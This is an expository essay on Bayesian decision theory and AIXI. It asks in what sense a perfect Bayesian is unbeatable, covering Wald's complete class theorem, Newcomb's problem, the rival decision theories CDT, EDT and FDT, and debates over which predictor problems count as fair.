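# Environments that punish an agent's decision procedure, and the claim that no agent can beat a perfect Bayesian

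## What it means to say that no agent can beat a perfect Bayesian

Bayesian decision theory is an account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A perfect Bayesian is an idealised agent that does all this without error and with unlimited computing power. Because it uses all its evidence and considers every option, people often call it unbeatable, meaning that other agents may equal it but none can do better.

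How far the claim holds depends on what "beat" means and what kind of world the agent faces. Statistics and AI theory both have exact versions of it. In statistics, Abraham Wald showed in the mid-twentieth century that, under certain conditions, the only rules worth considering are those a Bayesian could use. In AI theory, Marcus Hutter defined an ideal learning agent called AIXI, which is a perfect Bayesian with a very broad set of hypotheses. Since 1969, philosophers have argued over problems in which something in the world predicts what the agent will do. The reasoning behind both results can fail in these problems.

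### The agent, its environment and AIXI

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the standard model. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) for every possible history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward based only on the history and the latest action.

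A policy is different from the *algorithm*, or decision procedure, that produces it. One chess program may find its moves by search while another looks them up in a stored table. If they choose the same move in every position, they have the same policy but different algorithms. An environment in the standard sense cannot respond differently to the two programs, because the algorithm is not among its inputs.

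The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected discounted reward:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu} = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t r_t\Big], \qquad \Gamma=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t$$

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t and γ<sub>t</sub> is the discount, which sets how much a reward at that step counts. Dividing by Γ keeps the value between 0 and 1.

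The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a *prior*, a weight w(ν) for each environment ν in some class M. Averaging the environments with these weights gives a single environment, the *mixture* ξ:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in M} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The expression ν(e<sub>1:t</sub> ‖ a<sub>1:t</sub>) stands for the probability, in environment ν, of the observations and rewards e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>t</sub> when the agent takes the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>t</sub>. A policy's value in the mixture is then just the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, and a Bayes-optimal policy is one that makes this average as high as possible:

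$$\pi^{*}_{\xi} \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}, \qquad V^{\pi}_{\xi}=\sum_{\nu\in M} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Learning is implicit in the formula. After a given history, each environment's weight rises or falls according to how well it predicted that history. Leike notes that maximising with the updated weights gives the same actions that the original policy already specified for that history.

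AIXI is the agent we get when M contains every computable environment (formally, a somewhat larger class) and the prior favours simple ones. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives each environment ν the weight 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup>, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. Each extra bit halves the weight. Program length depends on the programming language, so the choice of reference language, the *universal Turing machine*, determines which environments count as simple.

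### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

The rule "maximise expected utility" doesn't specify how an agent should work out what would follow from each action, and there is more than one way to do that. A *decision theory* is a general rule that takes the description of a problem and returns an action. The main theories disagree about a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In the version of *Newcomb's problem* in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

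*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) judges an act by what it is evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected payoff is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking one. The CDT agent therefore takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor foresaw the choice.

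Three newer theories recommend taking one box on different grounds. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* (TDT), the agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its own algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside the predictor's model. Under Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), the agent picks the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then follows that policy whatever it observes. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome, given everything that depends on that function.

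FDT and EDT can lead to different choices. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Under EDT, the agent should not smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Under both CDT and FDT, the agent should smoke. FDT's reason is that the lesion, unlike a predictor's forecast, does not depend on the agent's decision function.

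All these theories can use the same prior and the same rule for updating. Calling an agent a perfect Bayesian specifies how it handles its beliefs but not which theory it follows. In ordinary problems, the choice of theory makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever the only events that correlate with an action are those it causes.

### Three readings of the claim

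A small example distinguishes the things people mean by "unbeatable". An agent must choose Left or Right once. In environment A, Left gives a reward of 1 and Right gives 0. In environment B, the rewards are reversed. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B.

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always Right | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
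| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The perfect Bayesian goes Left.

**Expected value by the agent's own prior.** On this reading, the claim is that no policy has a higher expected value than the Bayesian's under the Bayesian's own prior. This is true by definition, because a Bayes-optimal policy is one that maximises that expected value. So if a rival does better in some environments, its prior-weighted losses in others must be at least as large as its prior-weighted gains. Always Right, for example, gains 1 in B, which has a prior weight of 0.1, and loses 1 in A, which has a weight of 0.9. The result doesn't show whether the prior is any good.

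**Dominance.** A stronger reading compares policies without using the agent's weights. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is *admissible*, or *Pareto optimal* in most work on AIXI. Under this reading, the claim is that no agent dominates a perfect Bayesian. Wald's *complete class theorem* is relevant to this claim.

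Rougier's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2015) gives the simplest form of the theorem. Suppose there are finitely many possible observations, actions and states of the world, and an agent may randomise between rules. Then a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every state a positive weight.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose a rival dominated a Bayes-optimal rule. The rival would do at least as well in every state and strictly better in one, and that state has positive weight, so the rival would have a higher weighted average. This is impossible, because the Bayes-optimal rule has the highest weighted average of any rule. The proof requires every state to have positive weight. Suppose the Left/Right agent has a third option, Up, which pays 1 in A and 0.5 in B, and its prior puts all its weight on A. Left and Up then have the same expected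 payoff, so the agent may choose Left, even though Up dominates it.

The converse, that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior, can be shown geometrically. With two states, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in those states. Randomising between two rules gives every point on the line between them, so the set of points is convex. An admissible rule lies on the upper right edge, where no other point is better in one state and at least as good in the other. Because the set is convex, a straight line can be drawn through that point with the entire set on one side. The slope of the line gives a weight for each state, and the rule is Bayes-optimal with those weights as the prior.

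Demski's essay *Complete Class* gives a numerical example of a rule that the theorem excludes. An agent chooses among three options whose payoffs in two possible worlds are (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). None of the three dominates another, but no prior would lead a Bayesian to pick the safe-looking (2, 2), because tossing a fair coin between the other two has an expected payoff of 5.5 in each world.

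A rule that looks sensible can also be dominated. *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) discusses a forecaster who predicts the next toss of a possibly biased coin by reporting the share of heads so far as the probability of heads. After three heads in three tosses, that forecaster gives tails a probability of zero, and the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty if the next toss lands tails. A Bayesian who in effect adds half a head and half a tail to the count does strictly better after any number of tosses, unless the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails. The example depends on the scoring rule, and Polson and Zantedeschi stress that, in general, a rule is admissible only relative to a criterion.

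Outside the finite case, the theorem needs more conditions. In Polson and Zantedeschi's version, the set of rules must be compact, which means roughly that a sequence of rules cannot approach a limit that is not an available rule, and the expected loss must not jump upwards at such a limit. Even then, an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules. According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), Bayes rules generally do not form a complete class if the space of possible states is not compact, so there can be rules outside the class that no Bayes rule dominates. Conversely, *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that a Bayes rule may be inadmissible, though not if it is the only optimal rule for its prior.

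AIXI considers infinitely many environments, but the easy direction of the proof still works because its weights are all positive and values stay between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter list Pareto optimality among AIXI's known properties, but they also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Rougier warns that an admissible rule does not necessarily dominate an inadmissible one. The inadmissible rule may instead be dominated by some other Bayes rule, with a different prior, that nobody has identified. Wald's theorem therefore does not show that a particular Bayesian does at least as well as a particular non-Bayesian whatever the world is like. In the Left/Right example it does not even favour the Bayesian's choice, because always Left, always Right and the coin toss are all admissible, and each is optimal for some prior.

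Most people probably take "unbeatable" to mean that no agent will earn more than the Bayesian in the real environment. As stated, that is false. If the real environment is B, the Bayesian goes Left and gets nothing, while an agent that always goes Right gets 1. That agent needs no insight or better theory of rationality, because its habit happens to suit B.

Leike and Hutter note that being optimal in the true environment requires knowing in advance which environment that is. An agent with that knowledge would earn 1 in A and 1 in B. The Bayesian expects 0.9, which is 0.1 less, because it lacks that knowledge. Leike proves the general inequality that the best value available in the mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the best values available in each environment separately. So the fact that a better-informed or luckier agent earned more is no objection to a Bayesian agent. A counterexample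 has to show something further, for instance that the Bayesian agent loses although it had all the relevant information.

If the Left/Right choice repeats and the environment is B, learning quickly closes the gap. The Bayesian gets 0 for going Left, concludes that it is in B, and goes Right from then on. But learning doesn't help if the rewards are different. Suppose Left gives 0.5 in both environments, while Right gives 1 in B, but in A a single step Right makes the reward 0 forever. For a Bayesian that assigns probability 0.9 to A, going Right has an expected value of 0.1 and going Left has 0.5, so it goes Left. Because Left gives the same reward in both environments, the Bayesian never learns which one it is in and keeps going Left. If it is in B, it gets 0.5 a round forever, while an agent that always goes Right gets 1.

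The Bayesian in this example correctly estimates its own reward, expecting 0.5 a round and getting 0.5 a round. Leike proves more generally that if the true environment has positive weight in the prior, the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges to the truth. Its estimates for other policies need not converge, so it may never try a better one. How often this happens depends on the prior, and Leike and Hutter construct "dogmatic" priors that keep AIXI following almost any given policy.

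### What the theorems assume

The results above rest on four assumptions. The counterexamples in the literature either violate one of them or satisfy all four but use a different meaning of "beat", usually comparing agents by their rewards in the actual environment instead of by expected value under the agent's own prior.

*The environment responds only to the agent's actions.* Leike's definition of an environment includes this assumption. Rougier's treatment of Wald's theorem makes a similar one, that given the observations, the probabilities of the unknown quantities do not depend on which action the agent chooses. Newcomb's problem does not meet this condition, because the predictor uses a model of the agent to decide whether to fill the box before the agent acts. The agent therefore affects its payoff other than through its action. An ordinary environment could have the same odds, with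 taking one box yielding the million 99% of the time, but the box would then fill in response to the choice, and CDT would take one box as well. People disagree about whether a loss to a predictor should count against an agent, and much of the dispute is over which features of the agent a fair problem may depend on.

*The agent stands outside its environment.* Leike calls this the dualistic model. He considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often untrue of agents in the real world, which are part of their environment and run on its physics. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses AIXI as its main example of an agent outside its environment. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so the world can also contain copies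 of the agent or things that predict it. It is then unclear what the agent should assume would happen if it acted differently, because its copies would presumably act differently too.

*The true environment has positive weight in the prior.* Statisticians call this the realisable case. Leike considers it a weak assumption if the class of environments is large enough, and that seems right for an agent outside a computable world. The assumption is much more demanding for an agent inside the world. Demski and Garrabrant observe that such an agent cannot hold even one complete model of its surroundings, so the true world is not among its hypotheses and several theoretical guarantees no longer hold. The convergence result is one of these, because its proof uses the positive weight directly. Expected value under the agent's own prior is still defined, but it averages over worlds that do not include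 the real one.

*Computation takes no time or resources.* AIXI is incomputable, and Leike shows that even a procedure that revises its answer indefinitely cannot, in general, settle on AIXI's actions, though it can get within any fixed margin of optimal value. Wald's theorem also leaves out the resources needed to compute a decision. Rougier, in a footnote to his definition of dominance, assumes that the two rules take about the same resources to compute. If they do not, a crude rule that produces a decision in time can do better than a Bayes-optimal rule that produces one too late, even in a world that satisfies the other three assumptions.

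## What the payoff depends on, and when a loss counts against the agent

When someone reports that a perfect Bayesian loses to a simpler agent, it helps to first find out which feature of the agent the payoff depends on. There are four main possibilities.

In the simplest case, the payoff depends on the action. A gambler who backs the winning horse collects her money, whatever made her choose it. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff also depends on a prediction of the action.

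A payoff can also depend on the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a blackmailer with a computer program that would publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim to the blackmailer can stop it. The blackmailer predicts the victim's response perfectly and starts the program only if the victim would pay. A victim who would pay therefore gets a blackmail letter and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses nothing because the blackmailer foresees the refusal and never sends a letter.

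Finally, the payoff can depend on the algorithm. Somebody might read a program's source code and reward it for using a certain method, whatever action the method leads to.

### The replacement test

We can test whether the payoff depends on the agent's algorithm by replacing the agent with another that has the same policy but a different algorithm. The replacement could be a stored table that lists, for every possible history, the action the original agent would have taken. If the table gets the same payoff as the original agent would have, the payoff depends at most on the agent's behaviour. If the payoff differs, it depends on the algorithm or on some other fixed feature of the agent.

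A different swap tests whether the payoff depends on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The replacement takes the same action in the situation the original agent faces but would act differently in some other one. In the blackmail case, a refuser gets no letter and never has to do anything, but a replacement who would pay gets a letter and loses $1,000.

| The payoff depends on | Example | New agent, same policy | New agent, same action here, different policy elsewhere |
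|---|---|---|---|
| The action | A bet on a horse | Same payoff | Same payoff |
| A prediction of the action | Newcomb's problem | Same payoff | Same payoff |
| The whole policy | The blackmail program | Same payoff | Payoff may change |
| The algorithm | A reward for using a certain method | Payoff may change | Payoff may change |

Neither swap shows whether the payoff depends on the agent's action or on a prediction of it, since a good predictor foresees the replacement's action too. To distinguish the two, one has to check whether somebody who had modelled the agent settled part of the payoff before it acted.

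The swaps apply to the rule that generates the payoffs, because a record of past results can mislead. Suppose vaccine B causes only a day's illness in people with the rarer of two genotypes, but by coincidence none of them has ever taken it. Everyone who took B was ill for a month, and everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week. The record shows equal outcomes for equal choices, even though the outcome also depends on genotype. Equal treatment under the rule requires only that the probability of each payoff match, so a record can also show different outcomes for agents the rule treats identically. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, for example, two one-boxers may receive different sums by chance.

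Newcomb's problem passes the test on its usual reading. If a one-boxing agent is replaced with a table whose only entry is "take the opaque box", and the predictor is as accurate with tables as with people, the table also finds the million 99% of the time. Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), imagines a different predictor, who scans the agent's brain for a neural property, E, that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. A table has no brain and therefore lacks E, so this predictor would expect it to take both boxes and would leave the opaque one empty. In this version the payoff depends on a physical feature that usually accompanies one-boxing. So a predictor's record of 99% accuracy does not by itself establish what the payoff depends on.

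In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent that takes only the opaque box because of a coin toss then does worse than one that takes only that box after reflection. This can look like a reward for reasoning in a certain way, but the two agents also have different policies, since the coin-tosser one-boxes with probability one half. The clause therefore does not make the payoff depend on the algorithm separately from the policy.

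The reward for choosing alphabetically fails the test because two agents can take the same action and get different payoffs. An experimenter pays $10 to an agent that picks X over Y because X comes first in the alphabet, and nothing to an agent that picks X for any other reason, such as wanting the $10. In another version, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if and only if it expects the agent to choose alphabetically. An expected-utility maximiser that could rewrite its own code in advance would rightly make itself choose alphabetically on that one occasion. It would therefore wish for a different algorithm, but that doesn't show that its current algorithm is flawed.

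In the *Discrimination* problem, the transparent box contains $1,000 and the opaque box, B, is empty if and only if the chooser runs timeless decision theory (TDT). Suppose B holds $1,000,000 for everyone else. No choice affects what is in B, so every sensible theory, including TDT, recommends taking both boxes. The TDT agent gets $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. A lookup table with the single entry "take both" behaves just as the TDT agent does, but gets $1,001,000. The TDT agent gets a million dollars less even though it made the same choice as the others and had no better one available. If the rule instead left B empty only for agents that run causal decision theory (CDT), TDT agents would get a million dollars more than CDT agents.

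### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Almost nobody thinks that *Discrimination* shows a fault in TDT, but opinions divide on Newcomb's problem. Both sides know in advance that one-boxers will usually leave far richer than two-boxers. *Riches and Rationality* presents the disagreement as a conversation between Chloe, a two-boxer, and Erica, a one-boxer. Chloe points out that Erica would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees but still thinks she chose correctly. They agree about the money but disagree about whether Chloe's smaller payoff is evidence that she chose badly.

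David Lewis gave the two-boxers' classic answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose, and that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded in a 1978 paper that someone who predicts behaviour well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich.

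Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this moral, and concluded with regret that they do not. Two-boxers would like to say that every theory is vulnerable in the same way, since a predictor could always reward whatever a given theory counts as irrational. Lewis tried to build such a predictor for evidential decision theory (EDT). Let M be the proposition that the million is in the box. As $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000, EDT recommends taking one box exactly when

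$$P(M\mid\text{one box}) > P(M\mid\text{two boxes}) + 0.001$$

Now suppose the predictor convincingly announces that he will leave the million if and only if he predicts the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is nearly conclusive evidence that the million is there, and taking both is nearly conclusive evidence that it isn't. The inequality therefore holds, and EDT recommends taking one box. If the irrational choice is taking both, then taking both is the strong evidence of the million, and EDT recommends that. If the two options tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more, so the options don't tie. Every case leads to a contradiction, so this predictor cannot exist.

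This does not affect *Discrimination*, because Lewis's result is about choices. A predictor can leave B empty for every agent that runs EDT. The money then depends on the agent's theory, so no choice is evidence of a fuller box. An evidentialist cannot foresee that a particular choice will bring riches and still count it as irrational, but a causalist in Newcomb's problem can. Lewis called the result a standoff because two-boxers can consistently deny that their poverty proves anything, and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

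### Where defenders of one-boxing draw the line

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a dilemma is unfair if it directly rewards or punishes a decision procedure, but they see nothing unfair "about rewarding or punishing agents for predictions about their actions". An agent may have no say in which procedure it runs, but it does choose its action, and in Newcomb's problem it needs only to be predictable as a one-boxer, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the charge of rewarding irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. It is reasonable to dismiss the success of choosing alphabetically in a problem made for it, because everyone already knows that this method gives bad answers in most problems, whereas nobody has shown beforehand that one-boxing is irrational.

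The condition has changed over time, and a counterexample can satisfy one version and violate another. Early work on TDT distinguished two classes of problem. In an *action-determined* problem, the payoff depends on nothing about the agent except actions it has already taken. In a *decision-determined* problem, the payoff may also depend on what the agent would choose in a decision it actually faces at some point, earlier or later. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, and CDT does as well as any agent can on action-determined problems. The blackmail program falls outside both classes for an agent that would refuse, because that agent never faces the decision about the letter. A more recent definition, which covers the blackmail program, calls a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on the agents' choices and policies and not directly on their algorithms.

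Yudkowsky and Soares say that, for an agent without false beliefs, functional decision theory (FDT) seems to do at least as well as its rivals in any problem where "the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". In a manuscript of the paper that they submitted to a philosophy journal, they referred to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". This wording fits the blackmail case better, since the refuser benefits from something she would do but never does. Both wordings are informal. Later writers defined a narrower version, which requires that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

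A causal theorist might reply that predictors like Newcomb's do not exist and that a theory of choice can ignore them. But the predictor does not have to be uncanny. If she is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing has the higher average return whenever

$$p\times 1{,}000{,}000 > (1-p)\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

which means whenever p is above 0.5005. People routinely predict each other better than that. Derek Parfit described a man stranded in the desert who promises a passing driver a reward once they reach town. If the man is the sort of person who will not pay when he is safely home, and his face gives him away, the driver leaves him there. The driver has no grudge against rational people. He wants his reward and is a fair judge of character.

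### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's manuscript, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there is no neutral standard of fairness by which FDT always wins. Which problems count as fair varies with what "depends" means. If an outcome depends on behaviour whenever the behaviour is evidence for it, then EDT will often outperform FDT on fair problems. Causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz grants that on one reading FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he considers that reading tailored to FDT.

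The replacement test avoids part of this difficulty. It compares the payoffs of two agents that behave alike, which requires no theory of dependence, so a causalist and an evidentialist should get the same result. But the test only shows that a payoff follows behaviour. If the payoff follows behaviour through a prediction made yesterday, the two sides can agree on the result and still disagree about whether the loss counts against the agent.

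Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents really do better. Suppose you would be ruined if a secret were published, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at picking people who will pay, but not infallible, so even someone who would refuse may get a letter. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get letters. Schwarz considers this insane, because you already have the letter and can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. Among people who have a letter, followers of CDT do far better.

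The arithmetic supports both sides. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09% of the people who would refuse, so a refuser loses $900 on average, while a payer loses $1,000. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, and below it refusers do better on average across everyone the blackmailer considers. But a refuser who receives a letter loses $1,000,000, while a payer who receives one loses $1,000.

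A commenter on Schwarz's post argued for the first average. The commenter's reason was that the situations in which FDT does badly cannot happen with a perfect predictor, and with a fallible one they are rarer than those in which it does well. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind all along. He accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population, but he preferred to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that measure, though he admitted that he could not prove it to be the better measure.

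Schwarz's *Procreation* case is harder to answer with an average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, his father would probably have had none, so FDT recommends that he have children. He does and is miserable, while a follower of CDT in his place stays childless and lives well. A man who made the FDT follower's choice by looking it up in a table would be just as miserable, so given that the man exists, his payoff depends only on his action. The commenter objected that a whole line of ancestors reasoning like this is inconsistent, and that if the link between father and son is only probable, FDT at least makes it more likely that the son exists. Schwarz replied that he had meant the probable link,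 and that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better there.

Schwarz has another explanation for why refusing blackmail can look wise. Changing what an agent cares about can produce the same behaviour. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse to pay, so potential blackmailers will leave it alone. If Schwarz wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem hardly ever comes up.

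### Equal opportunity

Wells accepts that wealth can be evidence of good choices, but only if the agents had the same chances. In *Bluecomb*, his example of unequal chances, the agent faces the two boxes from Newcomb's problem, but an observer has filled the opaque one if and only if the agent appears to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is richer but chooses worse, leaving $1,000 behind every time. Wells thinks the same is true in the case of the predictor who scans for E, where one-boxers do well because people with E usually find a full box.

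The comparison with eye colour fits the brain scanner better than it fits a predictor who models the agent's reasoning. A blue-eyed agent that starts taking both boxes in *Bluecomb* gets $1,001,000 nearly every month. No agent can do that month after month against a predictor who tracks what it will do, because the prediction changes when the agent's choice does. Wells would answer that the contents of the box are already outside the agent's control on any given day, and that this is what opportunity means. Arif Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives a different argument against the defence. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of his own accord, but a hidden device would have forced him to do it if he had wavered. Many philosophers say that the device deprives him of any alternative. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees with them cannot also claim that two-boxers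 lacked the opportunity to get a million dollars.

Wells then looks for a problem that gives everyone the same chances and still separates the two theories. In his *Newcomb Coin Toss*, a fair coin settles whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying makes no difference to its contents. Afterwards, a predictor guesses whether the agent will pay, and sets a light:

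| In the box | Prediction | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | Takes it for free | On |
| Invoice | Pays for it | Off |
| Cheque | Pays for it | On or off, by coin toss |
| Invoice | Takes it for free | On or off, by coin toss |

The agent can look at the light at no cost before deciding, or pay a fee of $2,000 to decide without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and an evidentialist sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have foreseen it, and the light would be off if the box held an invoice. So the box must contain the cheque, and she makes $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is 2/3 and her expected gain is about $2,667. EDT therefore recommends paying. If the light is off, EDT also recommends paying, because taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying means an expected loss of about $3,667. Before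 she looks, though, she can see that paying for the box whatever the light does loses $2,000 on average, while taking it for free gains $1,000. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee to protect herself from her own later choice, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a month on average.

The causalist looks at the light, notices that paying never changes what is in the box, and takes the box for free. She gains $1,000 a month on average. The predictor controls only the light, and the coin works the same way for both agents. A table that made the same choices as the evidentialist would lose as much as she does, so this problem also passes the replacement test. An agent that fixed its whole policy in advance would also look at the light and take the box, both for free, so the result doesn't favour CDT alone.

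One defence is that evidentialists lose only because they cannot bind themselves. If they could give a proxy written instructions to look at the light and then take the box for free, they would do as well as causalists. Wells replies that causalists in his problem cannot bind themselves either, so this shared disadvantage cannot explain why evidentialists end up poorer. That seems right, although an evidentialist may still prefer to describe the case as one where free information is harmful.

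*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* defends EDT more directly. It denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which his main claim is true. It distinguishes four problems that his example could be, and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, offers another case with a sequence of choices where EDT predictably does worse than CDT. He concludes more generally that, for almost any pair of theories, some cases favour one and some favour the other, so a higher average return in Newcomb's problem doesn't show much.

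### Testing acts or testing theories

Preston Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks that success is the right test and that the dispute is about what to vary in the experiment. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist, who learns what a drug does by changing the drug and holding everything else fixed. A decision theorist runs thought experiments and measures how much the agent gets of what it values.

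He borrows a version of Newcomb's problem from the philosopher James Joyce. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. Last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse. If we vary your act and hold the bank balance fixed, accepting always leaves you $1,000 richer than refusing. If we instead vary your decision theory, and the psychologist predicts each kind of agent accurately, people whose theory recommends refusing tend to get $1,000,000, while people whose theory recommends accepting tend to get $1,000. Both results are causal and correct, but they answer different questions. One can therefore recommend one-boxing (here, refusing the $1,000) without giving up the causal notion of expected utility.

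Followers of EDT tend to end up rich in the original problem. But if the psychologist tells you your balance before you decide, followers of EDT and CDT both accept the $1,000, and both tend to end up poor. Greene wants a theory that succeeds in both versions, which EDT does not.

Experiments measure how an agent fares in the real situation, while rational choice depends on what the agent has reason to believe. Greene addresses this mismatch by starting from a full description of the agent's beliefs and then constructing a situation in which those beliefs are neither mistaken nor incomplete in ways that matter. An agent tested in that situation does not fail merely because it was misinformed. This removes one common source of bad counterexamples, in which the "irrational" rival has a lucky belief.

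However, varying only the theory does not exclude *Discrimination*, because running TDT causes box B to be empty, so the experiment would still show a loss. To discount that loss, we need either a fairness condition or a requirement that success carry over to other problems. The second is less arbitrary, but it makes the verdict depend on which other problems we include and how much weight we give each.

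### Opponents who respond to how an agent thinks

Some people object that excluding such problems is too convenient, because real opponents do respond to how an agent thinks. A program that can read another program's source code may refuse to deal with it because of what the code contains, and people often treat a kindness done from calculation differently from the same kindness done from affection. If enough of the world is like this, an agent whose theory wins on every fair problem could still do badly.

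Schwarz makes a similar point by imagining an engineer who chooses an agent's decision rule and wants the agent to collect as much utility as possible over its lifetime. If somebody is going to offer FDT agents a choice between bad and worse options, and CDT agents a choice between good ones, the engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. The commenter on his post replied that a decision theory can improve an agent's choices but cannot change which theory the agent started with, so no theory can solve this problem and it hardly counts against FDT.

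I think the engineer and the commenter are answering different questions. The engineer is asking which agent to build, so every effect of that choice matters to her, including how others react to the agent's source code. The commenter is asking what an agent should choose once it exists. If the engineer expects her agent to meet the predictor in *Discrimination*, she has a good reason to avoid TDT, but a TDT agent already facing that predictor has no reason to choose differently. The two questions are harder to separate if the agent can rewrite itself beforehand, because its actions then affect its own algorithm.

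A fair comparison also puts conditions on the agents. Yudkowsky and Soares require accurate beliefs, and Greene's construction has the same purpose. In the early work on TDT, the loss also had to be systematic, to rule out bad luck, and foreseeable by the agent, to rule out surprises. That work also excluded agents that value a way of thinking for its own sake. Isaac Asimov reportedly said he would refuse the predictor's bribe. Someone who would rather give up a million dollars than reason like a one-boxer has not failed by his own standards when he goes home with a thousand, because money was not all he wanted.

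A problem can single out one theory even with such agents and a payoff that passes the replacement test. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent, and they admit that they have no principled general way to turn it into an equivalent game against another theory.

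## Testing agents in environments that simulate them

Arguments about predictors usually rest on what an imagined agent would do. Researchers have also programmed problems with predictors and run learning agents in them. Most of these agents use *reinforcement learning*, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring reward. The experiments show which agents lose and why, but they don't settle whether losing to a predictor counts against an agent.

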